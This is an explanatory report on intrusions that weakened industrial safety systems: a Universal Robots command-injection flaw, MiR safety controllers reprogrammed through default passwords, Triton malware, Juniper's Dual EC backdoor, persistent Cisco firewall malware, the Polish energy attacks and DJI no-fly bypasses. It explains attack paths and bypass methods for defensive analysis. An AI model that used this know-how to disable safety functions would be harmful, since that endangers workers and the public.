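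On 11 May 2026 Universal Robots published *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), an advisory titled with the flaw's number in the public catalogue of security flaws. The flaw is in the Dashboard Server, a PolyScope 5 service that accepts commands over a network. The service passed some of its input to the operating system without proper checks, so an intruder could run commands there without logging in. Universal Robots rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 and describes the result as a compromise of the controller. An attack is possible only if the owner has switched the service on and the intruder can reach it over the network.

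Version 5.25.1 of PolyScope 5 fixes the flaw. One version of the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NIST's *CVE-2026-8153 Detail*, lists 5.21.1 as the first safe release. An owner running 5.22 who relied on that entry would have seen no reason to update.

Vera Mens of the security company Claroty found the flaw. In SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, she explains that the arm's control box contains a general-purpose Linux computer. She adds that factory networks often have few internal barriers, so an intruder who gets into such a network may reach many robots. In her view, the least severe outcome is complete control of a single arm, which may endanger people.

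Accounts differ on whether anyone has exploited the flaw. Universal Robots stated in its advisory that CISA had received no reports of public exploitation, and CISA's *ICSA-26-134-17* (2026) confirmed this three days later. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38911 · Universal Robots · Polyscope* (2026), an entry in a Russian security company's database, says exploitation "in the wild" has been confirmed, but names no victim, date or source. OffSeq's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* (2026), a tracking page with data from October 2026, lists no exploitation, no public attack code and no attack traffic at OffSeq's own sensors. OffSeq adds that missing evidence does not prove safety, and a factory might well fail to recognise an intrusion or prefer not to report it. Even so, Positive Technologies' unsupported claim is weak evidence against several sources that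 found no exploitation.

Nobody has publicly shown that an intruder can change safety limits through this flaw. The advisory does not mention safety limits, and Mens describes controlling the arm but does not report a test that changed its limits. Controlling the arm is dangerous in itself if the tool is sharp or the integrator has set generous limits, but if the limits are intact, the safety controller would still stop an arm that moved too fast.

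Martin Olesen, who heads software product management at Universal Robots, told Dodds in August 2026 that fears of hackers making the arms hit workers are not warranted today. He said independent safety functions should keep the speed and force limits in place "even if the main application controller is compromised". This is a good answer to the concern that an intruder could command a dangerous movement, but it does not address the 2017 method, in which the intruder rewrites the limits and the safety functions then enforce the new ones.

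It is therefore unclear whether the safety controller in a current arm will accept a new configuration from a main computer that an intruder controls. Olesen is right if the controller requires proof of approval that the main computer cannot produce, but the weakness that IOActive reported is still there if a valid-looking file and a restart are enough. An independent laboratory could find out by testing a physical arm.

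## Safety controllers reprogrammed over a network: MiR robots and the Triton attack

Safety controllers in at least two kinds of machine have accepted changes from people who had no permission to make them. In 2019, researchers replaced the program in the safety controller of a MiR transport robot. Two years earlier, intruders had done much the same at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, using malware called Triton. Both groups loaded their changes over a network, using the same route as engineers.

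A safety controller's program is a set of rules that connect its inputs to its outputs, such as "if a scanner detects something in this zone, cut the power to the motors". Replacing the program can remove a rule altogether, rather than just weaken it as raising a speed limit does.

### How researchers switched off a MiR robot's safety stop

The MiR100 carries loads through factories and hospitals, with no fence separating it from people. Its laser scanners signal the safety controller when to cut motor power. They also send measurements to the main computer, which uses them to navigate and avoid obstacles.

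SICK, a German maker of sensors and safety equipment, supplies the safety controller in MiR's robots. Anyone with the controller's password can reprogram it over a network, and MiR left SICK's default password unchanged. NIST's *CVE-2020-10276* (2020), the US government's database entry on the flaw, notes that this password is easy to find in manuals.

Getting onto the network was not much harder. Each robot ran its own wireless network for initial set-up, which also had a default password. The robot's internal network had no barriers between devices, so anyone who joined it could reach all of them, including the safety controller.

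*Case study* (Taurer, Breiling and colleagues, 2019), a short paper from the Austrian institute Joanneum Research, reports that the researchers used these weaknesses to disable the safety system remotely. They loaded the controller with a program that ignored the scanners. Zhu and colleagues, including one of these researchers, write that the robot then still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them. A similar change could disable the emergency stop.

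*Case Studies*, by the Spanish robot-security company Alias Robotics, describes a demonstration in which a robot of more than 70 kg, with its safety function off, hit an object at 1.5 m/s. The collision formula in ISO/TS 15066, with the standard's values for the lower leg, gives a force of about 2,200 N for a 70 kg robot hitting a person's shin at that speed. The limit for a brief impact is 260 N, and the robot would have to move at less than 0.18 m/s to stay within it. These figures are approximate because the formula was meant for robot arms, but they show why a transport robot has to stop before it touches anyone, since it is too heavy to collide gently at a useful speed.

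### Why the change was hard to notice

According to NIST's entry, the change is hard to detect "before something happens", because navigation still works. The main computer normally steers around people, so the safety controller rarely has to act. The missing stop matters only when the main computer fails to avoid someone, perhaps because a person steps out from behind a shelf or the software has a fault.

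A simple check could miss the problem as well. If a worker puts a box in the robot's path, the main computer may steer the robot around it even if the safety controller would no longer stop the robot. Pressing the emergency-stop button tests only the rule for that button, which an intruder could leave unchanged. A better test is to put an object inside the protected zone and confirm that the safety controller itself has cut the power. Comparing checksums would help only if the intruder had not forged the new one.

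### Which robots the fix reached

MiR's main remedy was to give each robot its own password. According to Mobile Industrial Robots' *PSA-007* (2021), every robot shipped since June 2020 has a unique password for the safety controller, printed on a sheet that comes with the robot. Mobile Industrial Robots' *PSA-002* (2021) describes the same change to the wireless network's password and advises owners to turn the network off after the initial set-up.

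Owners of robots shipped before June 2020 have to change both passwords themselves. MiR lists all software versions as affected by the safety-controller flaw, which suggests that a software update does not replace the password. CISA's October 2021 advisory, *Mobile Industrial Robots Vehicles and MiR Fleet Software*, makes this easy to miss. It covers ten flaws in five robot models and the company's fleet software, gives 2.10.2.1 as the first unaffected software version, and repeats MiR's general advice to update and to change default passwords. An owner who only installed the update could believe the robot was safe while its safety controller still had the default password.

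Zhu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the manufacturer had fixed the flaw, but this is certain only for new robots. MiR had made more than 5,000 robots by then, according to Idaho State University's *Vulnerabilities Leave Automated Mobile Robots Susceptible to Attack* (2021). There is no public count of how many were built before the fix, or how many of their owners changed the password. Alias Robotics' *The week of Mobile Industrial Robots' bugs* estimates that robots stay in use for ten years or more, so some of the older ones may still be working after 2030. It also says that the flaws affect other manufacturers' robots built on MiR's, including some in airports and hospitals. Owners of those robots may not realise that MiR's instructions apply to them.

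Alias Robotics and MiR disagreed about how to handle the flaws. Alias reported them in May 2020 and published 14 of them after 50 days instead of its usual 90. It accuses MiR of disregarding reports from other researchers in 2019 and of demanding a ten-year confidentiality agreement before discussing cooperation. However, Taurer and colleagues wrote in November 2019 that MiR had acknowledged the safety-controller flaw and was addressing it. MiR may well have taken the report seriously but acted slowly, since it shipped robots with the default password until June 2020.

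Alias also sells a security product for MiR robots, so it has an interest in making the danger look severe. But MiR's own advisory confirms the flaw and rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. CISA rates it 8.8, on the assumption that an intruder must first get onto a network close to the robot. CISA noted that attack code was public, but neither CISA nor MiR reports any use of the flaw against a customer. MiR now has a page called *Safety and Security Updates*, where it publishes its security advisories and invites outsiders to report flaws.

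### What a safety instrumented system does

A petrochemical plant's ordinary control system keeps temperatures, pressures and flows at the values the operators want. A safety instrumented system is separate equipment that shuts the process down if it becomes dangerous. Industrial Cyber's *TRITON malware ‘will likely continue’ threatening ICS systems, global critical infrastructure sector* lists the system's parts as sensors, "logic solvers" and final control elements. For example, a sensor measures the pressure in a vessel, the logic solver compares it with a limit, and a valve closes if the pressure is too high. The logic solver is a safety controller, like the SICK controller in a MiR robot.

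The Saudi plant used Tricon safety controllers from Schneider Electric's Triconex range. They protected the plant's burners and sulphur recovery, among other things, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. If a burner's flame goes out and the fuel keeps flowing, gas can build up and explode, and sulphur recovery involves toxic gases.

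These controllers act only when something else has gone wrong, so disabling them does not by itself cause an accident. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes the danger as severe damage and deaths if the plant entered an unsafe state while the intruders controlled its safety system. A fault could have caused such a state, or the intruders might have caused it themselves, since they had reached the network of the ordinary control system.

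### How the intruders reached the controllers

The most detailed public account of the intrusion is in the US indictment, which Dark Reading summarises. In May 2017 the intruders got into the company's office network by a method the prosecutors did not disclose. From there they reached a server that stored past measurements from the plant and was therefore connected to the control network. They used this server and stolen login details to get into an engineering workstation, a computer on which engineers program and maintain controllers. They installed a backdoor, a hidden way to get back in, on the workstation and studied how it communicated with the safety controllers.

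The last barrier was a physical key switch on the controllers. In the "run" position, it prevents anyone from loading new code over the network, and a remote intruder cannot turn it, even with every password. To change the program, an engineer has to go to the controller and turn the key to "program", and should turn it back afterwards.

The intruders found that some of the plant's controllers were in the "program" position. It is unclear how many were, or why. An engineer may have forgotten to turn a key back, or staff may have wanted to avoid walking to the cabinet for every change. Leaving a robot in maintenance mode after a repair is a similar lapse, but the robot then moves slowly, so somebody will probably notice. A safety controller in "program" still protects the plant as before, so operators see nothing unusual that would lead them to check the key.

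### Two shutdowns

In June 2017 the intruders installed an early version of Triton on one of these controllers, and the safety system shut the plant down within minutes. In August they installed an updated version on another controller whose key was set to "program", and the malware copied itself to more controllers within hours. The safety system then shut the plant down again.

The intruders did not want either shutdown, if the US government's account is right. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* says the conspirators designed Triton to make the safety system operate unsafely while it appeared to be working normally. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* says the malware changed the controller's firmware in memory so the intruders could run their own code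 there and disable the safety system. But Triton contained programming errors. The FBI reports that several controllers detected a resulting anomaly and the plant went into its safe state, an interruption that lasted several days according to CISA.

The investigation that followed uncovered the malware and the intruders. The intruders had kept their access to the plant for weeks after the June shutdown, so whoever investigated that shutdown evidently did not remove them. Even after August, they came back and broke into a file server to find out how the company had responded.

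The automatic shutdown worked here, but it is not a dependable defence against this kind of attack. A safety controller checks itself for faults, and Triton's errors looked like a fault. The controllers might not have detected malware without those errors, and the operators would have seen a safety system that seemed to work, much as the owner of an altered MiR robot sees that the robot still avoids obstacles.

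SecurityWeek reports that Robert Lee, head of the industrial-security company Dragos, called Triton "the first piece of malware specifically designed to kill people". His description goes somewhat beyond the public evidence. Nobody was hurt, and the shutdown came before the intruders could use the control they had gained, so their purpose has to be inferred. They may have meant to cause an explosion immediately or to prepare for one that could be triggered later. But they returned with an improved version of the malware after the first shutdown and tried to keep the safety system looking normal, which is hard to explain if they only wanted to stop production.

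### Attribution, sanctions and charges

Triton was first linked to Russia in October 2018, according to SiliconANGLE's *Russian government employees indicted for hacking critical infrastructure* (2022). In 2020, the US Treasury sanctioned the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, a Russian state institute that works for the armed forces, for helping to build the malware.

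In June 2021 a grand jury in Washington indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, on charges of conspiracy to damage an energy facility, attempting to damage one, and conspiracy to commit computer fraud. The first two charges carry up to 20 years in prison each and the third up to five. The Department of Justice made the charges public on 24 March 2022, and the State Department offered a $10 million reward for information. Prosecutors also allege that between February and July 2018 the group researched similar refineries in the United States and tried and failed to get into the computers of the company that owned them.

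The Department of Justice did not name the plant. E&E News' *U.S. indicts elite Russian hackers for energy blitz* identifies it as Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on the Red Sea. Hart Energy reports that the British government also placed the attack in Saudi Arabia.

The institute's applied-research centre had publicly described its work on threats to critical infrastructure as defensive. The Department of Justice notes that an indictment is only an allegation, so the account of how the intruders moved through the plant rests largely on what prosecutors say they can prove. The malware and the shutdowns are better established, because the FBI and CISA describe them in technical documents written for other plants.

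### Separate controllers with shared programming paths

The safety controllers in the MiR robot and at the Saudi plant were separate from the ordinary controls. This separation does not stop someone from rewriting the safety rules unless the path for programming the safety controllers is also separate.

In a MiR robot, the network path to the safety controller was short, and anyone within wireless range who knew two default passwords could use it. At the plant attacked with Triton, the path ran through an office network, a data server and a workstation. Most of those connections probably had an ordinary purpose, such as giving office staff access to production figures.

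The FBI recommends that plants put safety controllers on an isolated network and connect the engineering workstation to no other network. A one-way gateway can send data from the safety system to the office, so staff there can read a pressure but nobody can send a program back. Engineers also carry files in on USB sticks and discs, which the FBI advises them to scan first. A robot could be isolated in a similar way if its safety controller accepted programs only through a socket behind a locked panel, but a technician would then have to visit every robot in the fleet to change a protected zone.

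The table compares how four protections would probably have worked in the two cases.

| Protection | MiR robot | Saudi plant | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique password for each safety controller | Would have stopped the researchers' method | Little help, since the intruders stole login details and controlled the workstation | Staff share it or save it on the workstation |
| Separate network for programming | Would have blocked access by wireless | Would have blocked the route from the office | Somebody adds a connection for convenience |
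| Physical key switch in "run" | Would have blocked the new program, if the controller had such a switch | Would have blocked the installation of Triton | Somebody leaves the key in "program" |
| Digital signature on each program | Would have blocked the altered program | Uncertain, since a flaw in the firmware might have let the intruders avoid the check | Staff keep the secret key on the workstation |

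The key switch has an advantage over the other three because nobody can operate it remotely, but it protects a plant only if staff return it to "run" after every change. The FBI therefore recommends written procedures for the position of each key, regular audits of the keys, locked cabinets, and an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a controller is in "program". The alarm is probably the most useful of these, since it alerts the people on shift even if nobody remembers to check the keys. An intruder who controls those screens might suppress the alarm, so somebody still has to check the keys in person now and then.

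Some industrial controllers have only a software version of the switch. It can stop a casual intruder, but someone who has taken over the engineering workstation may be able to turn it off.

### Changes since 2017, and later attacks

In June 2018 Schneider Electric released version 11.3 of the Tricon controller's software to address the flaw that Triton had used. It added further protection to a newer model, the Tricon CX, from version 11.4 onwards. In 2022 the FBI warned that older versions were still in use and vulnerable to a similar attack. Plants that bought these controllers early have to secure them themselves, as do owners of older MiR robots. This can be expensive for a refinery, because replacing a safety controller may mean stopping the process it protects.

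The FBI also thinks someone could design a similar attack for other manufacturers' safety systems. The group behind Triton kept looking for targets after 2017, and SecurityWeek reports that these included sites in other regions with different safety systems. CISA says people associated with the Russian institute also targeted a US company's facilities to try to reach its industrial systems. As of March 2022, CISA had no information that they had intentionally disrupted any US energy site.

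Threatpost reports that Triton hit a second target in the Middle East in 2019, but gives few details. The FBI's notice, published at about the same time, mentions Triton's use only at the Saudi plant, in June and August 2017. The group may have broken into a second company without installing Triton on its safety controllers. As of October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case after 2017 of an intruder reprogramming a separate safety controller at a working site. But such a case could stay secret, and the Saudi plant might not have found Triton if the malware had worked.

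Attackers have since removed safety rules from ordinary industrial controllers, which is easier than reprogramming a safety controller. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with six other US agencies, describes attacks on local government services, water systems and energy companies since at least March 2026. The attackers looked for controllers reachable from the internet and connected to them with the manufacturers' programming software. At one site they loaded a program that kept the normal functions but overrode the instructions for staying within safe operating limits. The agencies found that such changes had disabled shutdowns and alarms, so equipment could become unsafe without operators being warned. The advisory reports disruption and financial loss but no injuries.

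The controllers it lists are general-purpose models from Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Siemens. A plant with a separate safety system could still shut down safely after such a change. A small waterworks may have no such system, in which case the shutdown rules in the general-purpose controller are its only automatic protection.

The agencies want manufacturers to ship controllers with safer default settings and to stop charging extra for basic security features. Alias Robotics made a similar complaint in 2020 about MiR, which required customers to buy a licence to get software updates. For controllers with a physical switch, the agencies advise owners to keep it in "run" and to return it there immediately after an update. In July 2026 they also warned engineers to check the program before turning the switch to "run", because doing so locks in any changes an intruder has already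 made.

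## Firewalls that let attackers in: Juniper, Cisco and the Polish energy sites

Robot manufacturers often rely on the customer's firewall to block outside access to their robots. In its May 2026 advisory, Universal Robots wrote that a company firewall typically prevents direct access to its arms from the internet. But a firewall is also a computer, with its own passwords and programming errors. Intruders have altered or taken over firewalls from Juniper, Cisco and Fortinet, and in Poland they went on to damage the industrial equipment behind the firewalls.

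### What a firewall can and cannot do

A firewall usually sits between two networks. One of its rules might let the integrator's office connect to a robot's maintenance service, while another blocks all other connections from outside. Firewalls can also divide a factory's internal network into zones, which engineers call segmentation, so that a computer in accounts cannot connect to a robot.

Many firewalls also connect remote staff through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that lets a distant laptop work as if it were inside the building. The VPN's login page usually has to be reachable from the internet, so strangers can reach it too.

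A firewall has no effect on traffic that takes another route, such as through a mobile modem in a robot's control cabinet. It also does not check whether a permitted command is dangerous. If the rules let an engineer's computer change a speed limit, they also let an intruder who controls that computer change it.

An intruder who takes over a firewall can rewrite its rules. At a Polish heat and power plant, intruders added a rule that let any traffic reach a particular device without being logged, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer-emergency team. They gave the rule a name similar to that of an institution already in the configuration, probably so that nobody would question it.

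### Juniper's altered random numbers

In December 2015 the American manufacturer Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software that runs its NetScreen firewalls. The code contained two backdoors. One was a hidden login that, according to The Star's *Juniper breach mystery starts to clear with new details on hackers* (2021), gave high-level access to customers' systems. The other let an eavesdropper who knew a secret number decrypt VPN traffic.

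Encryption depends on random numbers that outsiders cannot predict. A firewall computes them from a secret internal value, called the state. ScreenOS used a generator called Dual EC, designed by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Its two public constants, P and Q, are points on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added together, and so multiplied by whole numbers. From a state s, the generator computes the point sQ and outputs most of one of its coordinates. It then takes its next state from the point sP.

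The weakness is that P is always some multiple of Q, so that P = dQ for some number d. For anyone who knows d,

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

Someone who knows d can work out the generator's next state from its output, and then predict every later "random" number. Juniper's version withheld only 2 of the coordinate's 32 bytes, leaving 65,536 possibilities to try. There is no publicly known practical way to predict the numbers without d, but whoever chooses Q can choose it so that they know d.

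In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) examined dozens of ScreenOS versions from nearly a decade and found that the unauthorised change to the generator replaced only a few constants, including Q. The firewalls encrypted traffic as before, so customers had little reason to suspect anything.

The weakness was older than the unauthorised change. Juniper claimed in 2013 that a second generator processed Dual EC's output before it left the device, but Checkoway and colleagues found that, in the default configuration, a programming error kept the second generator from ever running. The 2008 release that introduced Dual EC also lengthened the random values that the firewall sends openly when a VPN connection starts, from 20 bytes to 32. An eavesdropper needs at least 26 bytes, so the old values were too short. From 2008 onwards, anyone who knew d for Juniper's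 original Q could have decrypted the traffic.

The researchers confirmed this on a real NetScreen firewall. They installed firmware containing their own Q and decrypted a single VPN connection without observing any other traffic. They had to match the firmware's checksum, as IOActive did with the robot arm's configuration. They did not have to forge a digital signature, because their device had no certificate installed to check one.

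According to CyberScoop, nobody has publicly confirmed who broke into Juniper, although the company's general counsel told Senator Wyden in 2020 that the intruder appeared to be a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit". Juniper declined to publish more about the intrusion, and Checkoway and colleagues do not know whether anyone had d for the original Q. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* names APT 5, a group linked to the Chinese government, as having altered the generator in 2012. It cites an internal document and two people involved in Juniper's investigation. Employees also told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had tied some contracts to the use of Dual EC. The Pentagon declined to discuss this.

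"Exceptional access" is a way into encrypted data reserved for the police or another authorised party. Checkoway and colleagues conclude that an intruder may not need to steal that party's key if they can replace it with their own. The same risk applies to any access a robot manufacturer keeps for itself.

### Cisco firewalls and verified start-up

In May 2025 government agencies brought in Cisco, another American maker of network equipment, to help investigate attacks on its ASA 5500-X firewalls. Cisco (2025) found that the intruders had used previously unknown flaws, turned off logging and deliberately crashed devices to prevent analysis. On some devices they had also altered the start-up program, which runs before the rest of the software. This change survived restarts and ordinary software upgrades, so Cisco released updates that check for and remove it.

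Cisco found altered start-up programs only on older models without verified start-up, which it calls Secure Boot. A device with Secure Boot first runs code that the manufacturer has fixed in the hardware. This code checks the digital signature on the start-up program and runs that program only if the signature is valid. The start-up program then checks the operating system in the same way. That first code has to be in hardware that an intruder cannot rewrite remotely, because otherwise the intruder could remove the check.

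The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, responded with emergency directive *ED 25-03* on 25 September 2025. Federal agencies had until the end of the next day to copy the memory of their internet-facing ASA devices and send it in for examination. They had to disconnect any compromised device from the network but leave it switched on. They also had to permanently retire any model whose support ended by 30 September, unless they could show that they still needed it. Cisco had already stopped supporting two of the compromised models in August 2022.

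CISA noted that verified start-up on Cisco's Firepower models would detect the alteration. That was true of the method known at the time, but in April 2026 Cisco disclosed that the same group had another method. It affected seven product lines, including the Firepower models that Cisco had listed the previous autumn as having verified start-up. Devices that intruders had entered before the September updates could remain infected after updating. According to CISA (2026), the intruders could then return without reusing the original flaws.

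Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, explains that the new malware saved itself whenever the firewall began an orderly restart, and set itself to run again afterwards. Pulling out the power cord removed the malware because it could not save itself first. Cisco still recommends erasing the device and reinstalling its software, because a sudden loss of power can damage the stored data.

Verified start-up probably missed this malware because it checks the signed programs but not every file and setting they later read. It also doesn't stop attackers from exploiting errors in genuine software, and the intruders had first entered through errors in Cisco's own code. The checks can also be faulty. Cisco (2022) fixed a flaw that could have let an attacker break the chain and run code at every start. A robot with verified start-up would likewise reject an altered control program, but if its limits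 were in an unsigned file, it would still load a speed limit that had been changed from 0.5 m/s to 1.5 m/s.

One infected firewall belonged to a US federal agency. Paganini (2026), in *CISA reports persistent FIRESTARTER backdoor on Cisco ASA device in federal network*, reports that intruders compromised it in September 2025 and that the malware survived the security updates. CyberScoop reports that CISA found the malware after noticing suspicious connections while monitoring the network. Such monitoring has to run on separate equipment because an intruder who controls a firewall can turn off its logs. Talos had attributed the group's earlier campaign to state-sponsored espionage, and neither Cisco nor CISA reports that it damaged any machinery.

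### Poland, 29 December 2025

The intruders in Poland did want to cause damage. During cold, snowy weather, they attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and two combined heat and power plants. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) calls it the first purely destructive cyberattack on the country's energy sector.

Every affected farm had a Fortinet device that served as both firewall and VPN gateway. Its login was open to the internet and required only a password, with no second factor such as a code from a phone. Some of the devices had also had serious known flaws for long periods, and companies in the industry often reuse passwords across sites. The intruders reset every firewall to its factory settings on the day of the attack, so CERT Polska could not recover complete logs, and it is uncertain which weakness let the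 intruders into each farm.

Much of the equipment inside the farms still had default passwords. The intruders corrupted the firmware or deleted the files of the remote terminal units, disabling them. A grid operator uses these computers to monitor and control a substation. Some of the units could have checked the signature on new firmware, but nobody had switched that feature on. Even if it had been on, the intruders could have bypassed it through a flaw in the firmware versions then installed.

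At two sites the intruders also disabled protection relays, which detect electrical faults and isolate them. Of all the damaged equipment, these relays are the most like a robot's safety controller. The intruders used a built-in account with a default password to delete files the relays needed, and the relays then shut down and could not restart. The account would have been disabled automatically if the installers had followed the manufacturer's recommendations.

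The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity. CERT Polska thinks the intruders had enough access to put generation at risk, although losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day. At the larger heat plant, which supplies nearly half a million customers, security software stopped malware that had begun overwriting files on more than 100 computers. *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) reports that heat supply was not interrupted.

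Intruders at the smaller plant halted industrial controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and a water-treatment system. The attack became public only in August 2026, when CERT Polska published its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The plant's operators reset the controllers and reloaded the programs from backups, and the 50,000 residents the plant supplies kept their heat and electricity. The operators started this work at about 7:30 a.m., while the intruders were still in the network. The intruders remained there until about 10:10.

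Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant that day, so its management first assumed one of them had made a mistake. CERT Polska investigated anyway because it knew of the other attacks. Managers at a factory where a robot behaves oddly after a service visit could easily make the same assumption and never look for an intruder.

The causes CERT Polska found were mostly weak access control, such as exposed logins and default passwords, which the owners and installers could have corrected. It describes no planted backdoor like the one in Juniper's software. Sources disagree about who the attackers were. CERT Polska names the group Static Tundra, which Paganini links to Russia's FSB security service. Rescana's *CERT Polska Report* says the security companies Dragos and ESET suggest Sandworm, a group tied to Russian military intelligence.

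### Safety functions on a hostile network

None of these attacks involved a robot, but they matter to anyone who installs one behind a firewall. If a robot's speed limit depends on the firewall keeping intruders out, a stolen VPN password can put a worker at risk. A designer should therefore assume that an intruder is already on the network, and perhaps in the robot's main computer, and make sure the safety functions still work.

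A signature check or a key switch on the safety controller can protect the limits, but the controller also needs trustworthy signals. Emergency-stop buttons and scanners can be wired directly to it, so their signals never cross the ordinary network. If safety signals must cross that network, the robot should stop when they fail to arrive. False signals are harder to deal with than missing ones, because an intruder can forge the message numbers and checksums that reveal accidental faults. The messages therefore also need cryptographic protection.

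A robot that stops when the network fails is easy to sabotage, since an intruder can halt production just by blocking messages. In most factories, a halt is much better than an injury. But some machines can safely keep running without the network. The Polish farms could continue to generate electricity without instructions from the grid operator.

### The case for segmentation

Replacing every robot that accepts commands from any computer on its network could take a decade or more. Until then, segmenting the network can greatly reduce the number of computers that an intruder could use to reach a robot. Suppose a factory has 400 office computers, each with a 0.5% chance of infection in a year. If all of them can reach the robots, the chance that an intruder can reach the robots through at least one of them is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 87%. If a firewall lets only one engineering workstation through,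 and the firewall has a 2% chance of being taken over, that chance falls to 1 − 0.995 × 0.98, or about 2.5%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the firewall.

These figures are invented, and real infections are not independent, because one infected computer often infects others. The Polish attacks are better evidence because the intruders met several kinds of barrier.

| Barrier | What happened |
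|---|---|
| Zones inside the farms' networks | Failed, because the intruders controlled the firewall that separated them |
| Grid operator's private mobile network | Failed, because any device on it could connect to any other |
| Smaller heat plant's own firewall | Withstood repeated login attempts, but the intruders had come in by another route |
| Different passwords on some farms' operator computers | Held, and those computers were not damaged |
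| Restricted serial link between farm and grid operator | CERT Polska reports no damage to the operators' control systems |

The intruders got from a wind farm into the smaller heat plant through a private mobile network. Grid operators use such networks to communicate with substations without using the internet. A controller at the plant was on the same network and still had its default password. CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack by this route, but its surveys found that networks in Poland commonly allowed such connections. A robot supplier that services its customers' machines over a private mobile network could create the same path between factories.

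The serial link is the best evidence for segmentation. Polish grid operators typically require communication with a farm to go through this link, which carries a narrow set of industrial messages rather than general network traffic. CERT Polska says this makes an attack on the operator's network from a compromised substation less likely. There is no proof here that the link stopped these intruders, since they may not have tried to cross it.

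CERT Polska recommends that owners treat a private mobile network outside their control as no more trustworthy than the internet, block connections between devices on it unless they are needed, and allow only the traffic the plant requires. It does not estimate the cost. Blocking unneeded connections and replacing default passwords should be cheap, because both are mostly changes to equipment owners already have. Dividing an old factory network is likely to cost more, because someone first has to find out which machines need to communicate, and a wrong rule can stop production.

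## DJI drones: a hidden developer mode and the end of the no-fly lock

The Chinese company DJI is the world's largest drone manufacturer. From 2013 its software blocked its drones from flying near airports and other sensitive sites. In 2017 some owners bypassed the block through a developer setting that DJI had left in one of its programs. From 2024 DJI gradually removed the block, and in most places its software now warns the pilot instead of stopping the drone.

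### How the no-fly lock worked

DJI's system is a form of geofencing. The drone finds its position by satellite and compares it with a stored map of zones. DJI expanded the map after one of its drones crashed in the White House grounds in January 2015. According to Kedmey (2015), the company announced an update that would block flight within 15.5 miles (25 km) of downtown Washington and around more than 10,000 airports. Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill to require geofencing on every drone sold in America, but it stalled (Leswing, 2015), so the block remained voluntary.

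The drone's safe states were hovering and landing. It hovered when it reached the edge of a blocked zone. DJI's *Unlock Flyzone Sample*, a page for software developers, notes that the pilot could not push it forward with the control sticks. If it got inside, it landed by itself. The pilot could steer it sideways on the way down but could not make it climb, according to DJI's description in Hunterbrook Media's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*.

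Some pilots had good reasons to enter a zone, such as inspecting a power plant. In July 2016 DJI announced software that let them override some blocks, according to Quartz's *DJI is letting people override its software*. A DJI unlocking guide and *DJI Removes Majority Of Its Drone Geofencing Restrictions*, by the drone dealer heliguy, describe the grades of zone.

| Zone | What the software did | What the pilot needed in order to fly |
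|---|---|---|
| Warning | Showed a message | Nothing |
| Enhanced warning | Showed a message to acknowledge | A tap on the screen |
| Authorisation | Blocked flight by default | A verified account, or approval from DJI |
| Altitude | Limited the height | Approval from DJI to fly higher |
| Restricted | Blocked flight | Approval from DJI |

In an authorisation zone, pilots could unlock the drone themselves for 24 hours. They entered a phone number, typed in a code sent by text message, and confirmed that they had permission to fly. Nobody checked that they had permission, but DJI had their phone number.

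To fly in a restricted zone, a pilot marked the area on a map, gave the dates and uploaded a permit. A DJI employee reviewed the request, ideally within an hour, and issued a certificate for a particular drone, identified by its serial number. Police and fire services could apply for long-term certificates valid nationwide. Unlike the safety password on a robot arm, DJI's certificate required approval from someone with no stake in finishing the job.

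### The developer setting of 2017

In 2017 owners learned that DJI had apparently left debugging code meant for its engineers in a desktop program for its drones. The code gave owners access to the settings for height, speed and no-fly zones. Sophos News' *Hacked drones flying up, up and away over geofencing restrictions* calls the change very simple and mentions a video of less than two minutes that showed how to raise the height limit to 2,500 feet (about 760 m).

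DJI made a mistake by shipping the control to customers with no check on who was using it. It could have removed the code from the customers' version, or required a certificate tied to the drone's serial number, as it already did for restricted zones.

Owners could also pay to have the limits removed. IBTimes UK describes a Russian company, CopterSafe, that charged $200 to remove the 500 m height limit on one model and $550 for a circuit board that removed the height, speed and no-fly limits on another. It also offered to remove the limit that stopped a drone from starting when its battery was very cold. One customer's drone climbed at 22 mph instead of the usual 7 mph.

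CopterSafe argued in its defense that limits should follow local laws. DJI's 500 m height limit was about four times the 400-foot ceiling that generally applies to small drones in the United States, but removing DJI's limit did not make the drone enforce the legal one instead. Christian Struwe, then DJI's head of European public policy, warned that disabling one safety feature could inadvertently disable others and make the drone behave unpredictably.

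DJI released updates for its main models and said they fixed the reported problems. Kevin Finisterre told reporters that the flaws he had disclosed were still there; he was one of several researchers who had warned the company since at least April 2017. Murison (2017), in *DJI Issues Firmware Update to Prevent Hackers Evading Geo*, found that owners were also going back to older firmware, which still had the flaws. DJI also said that its warranty did not cover damage from modifications.

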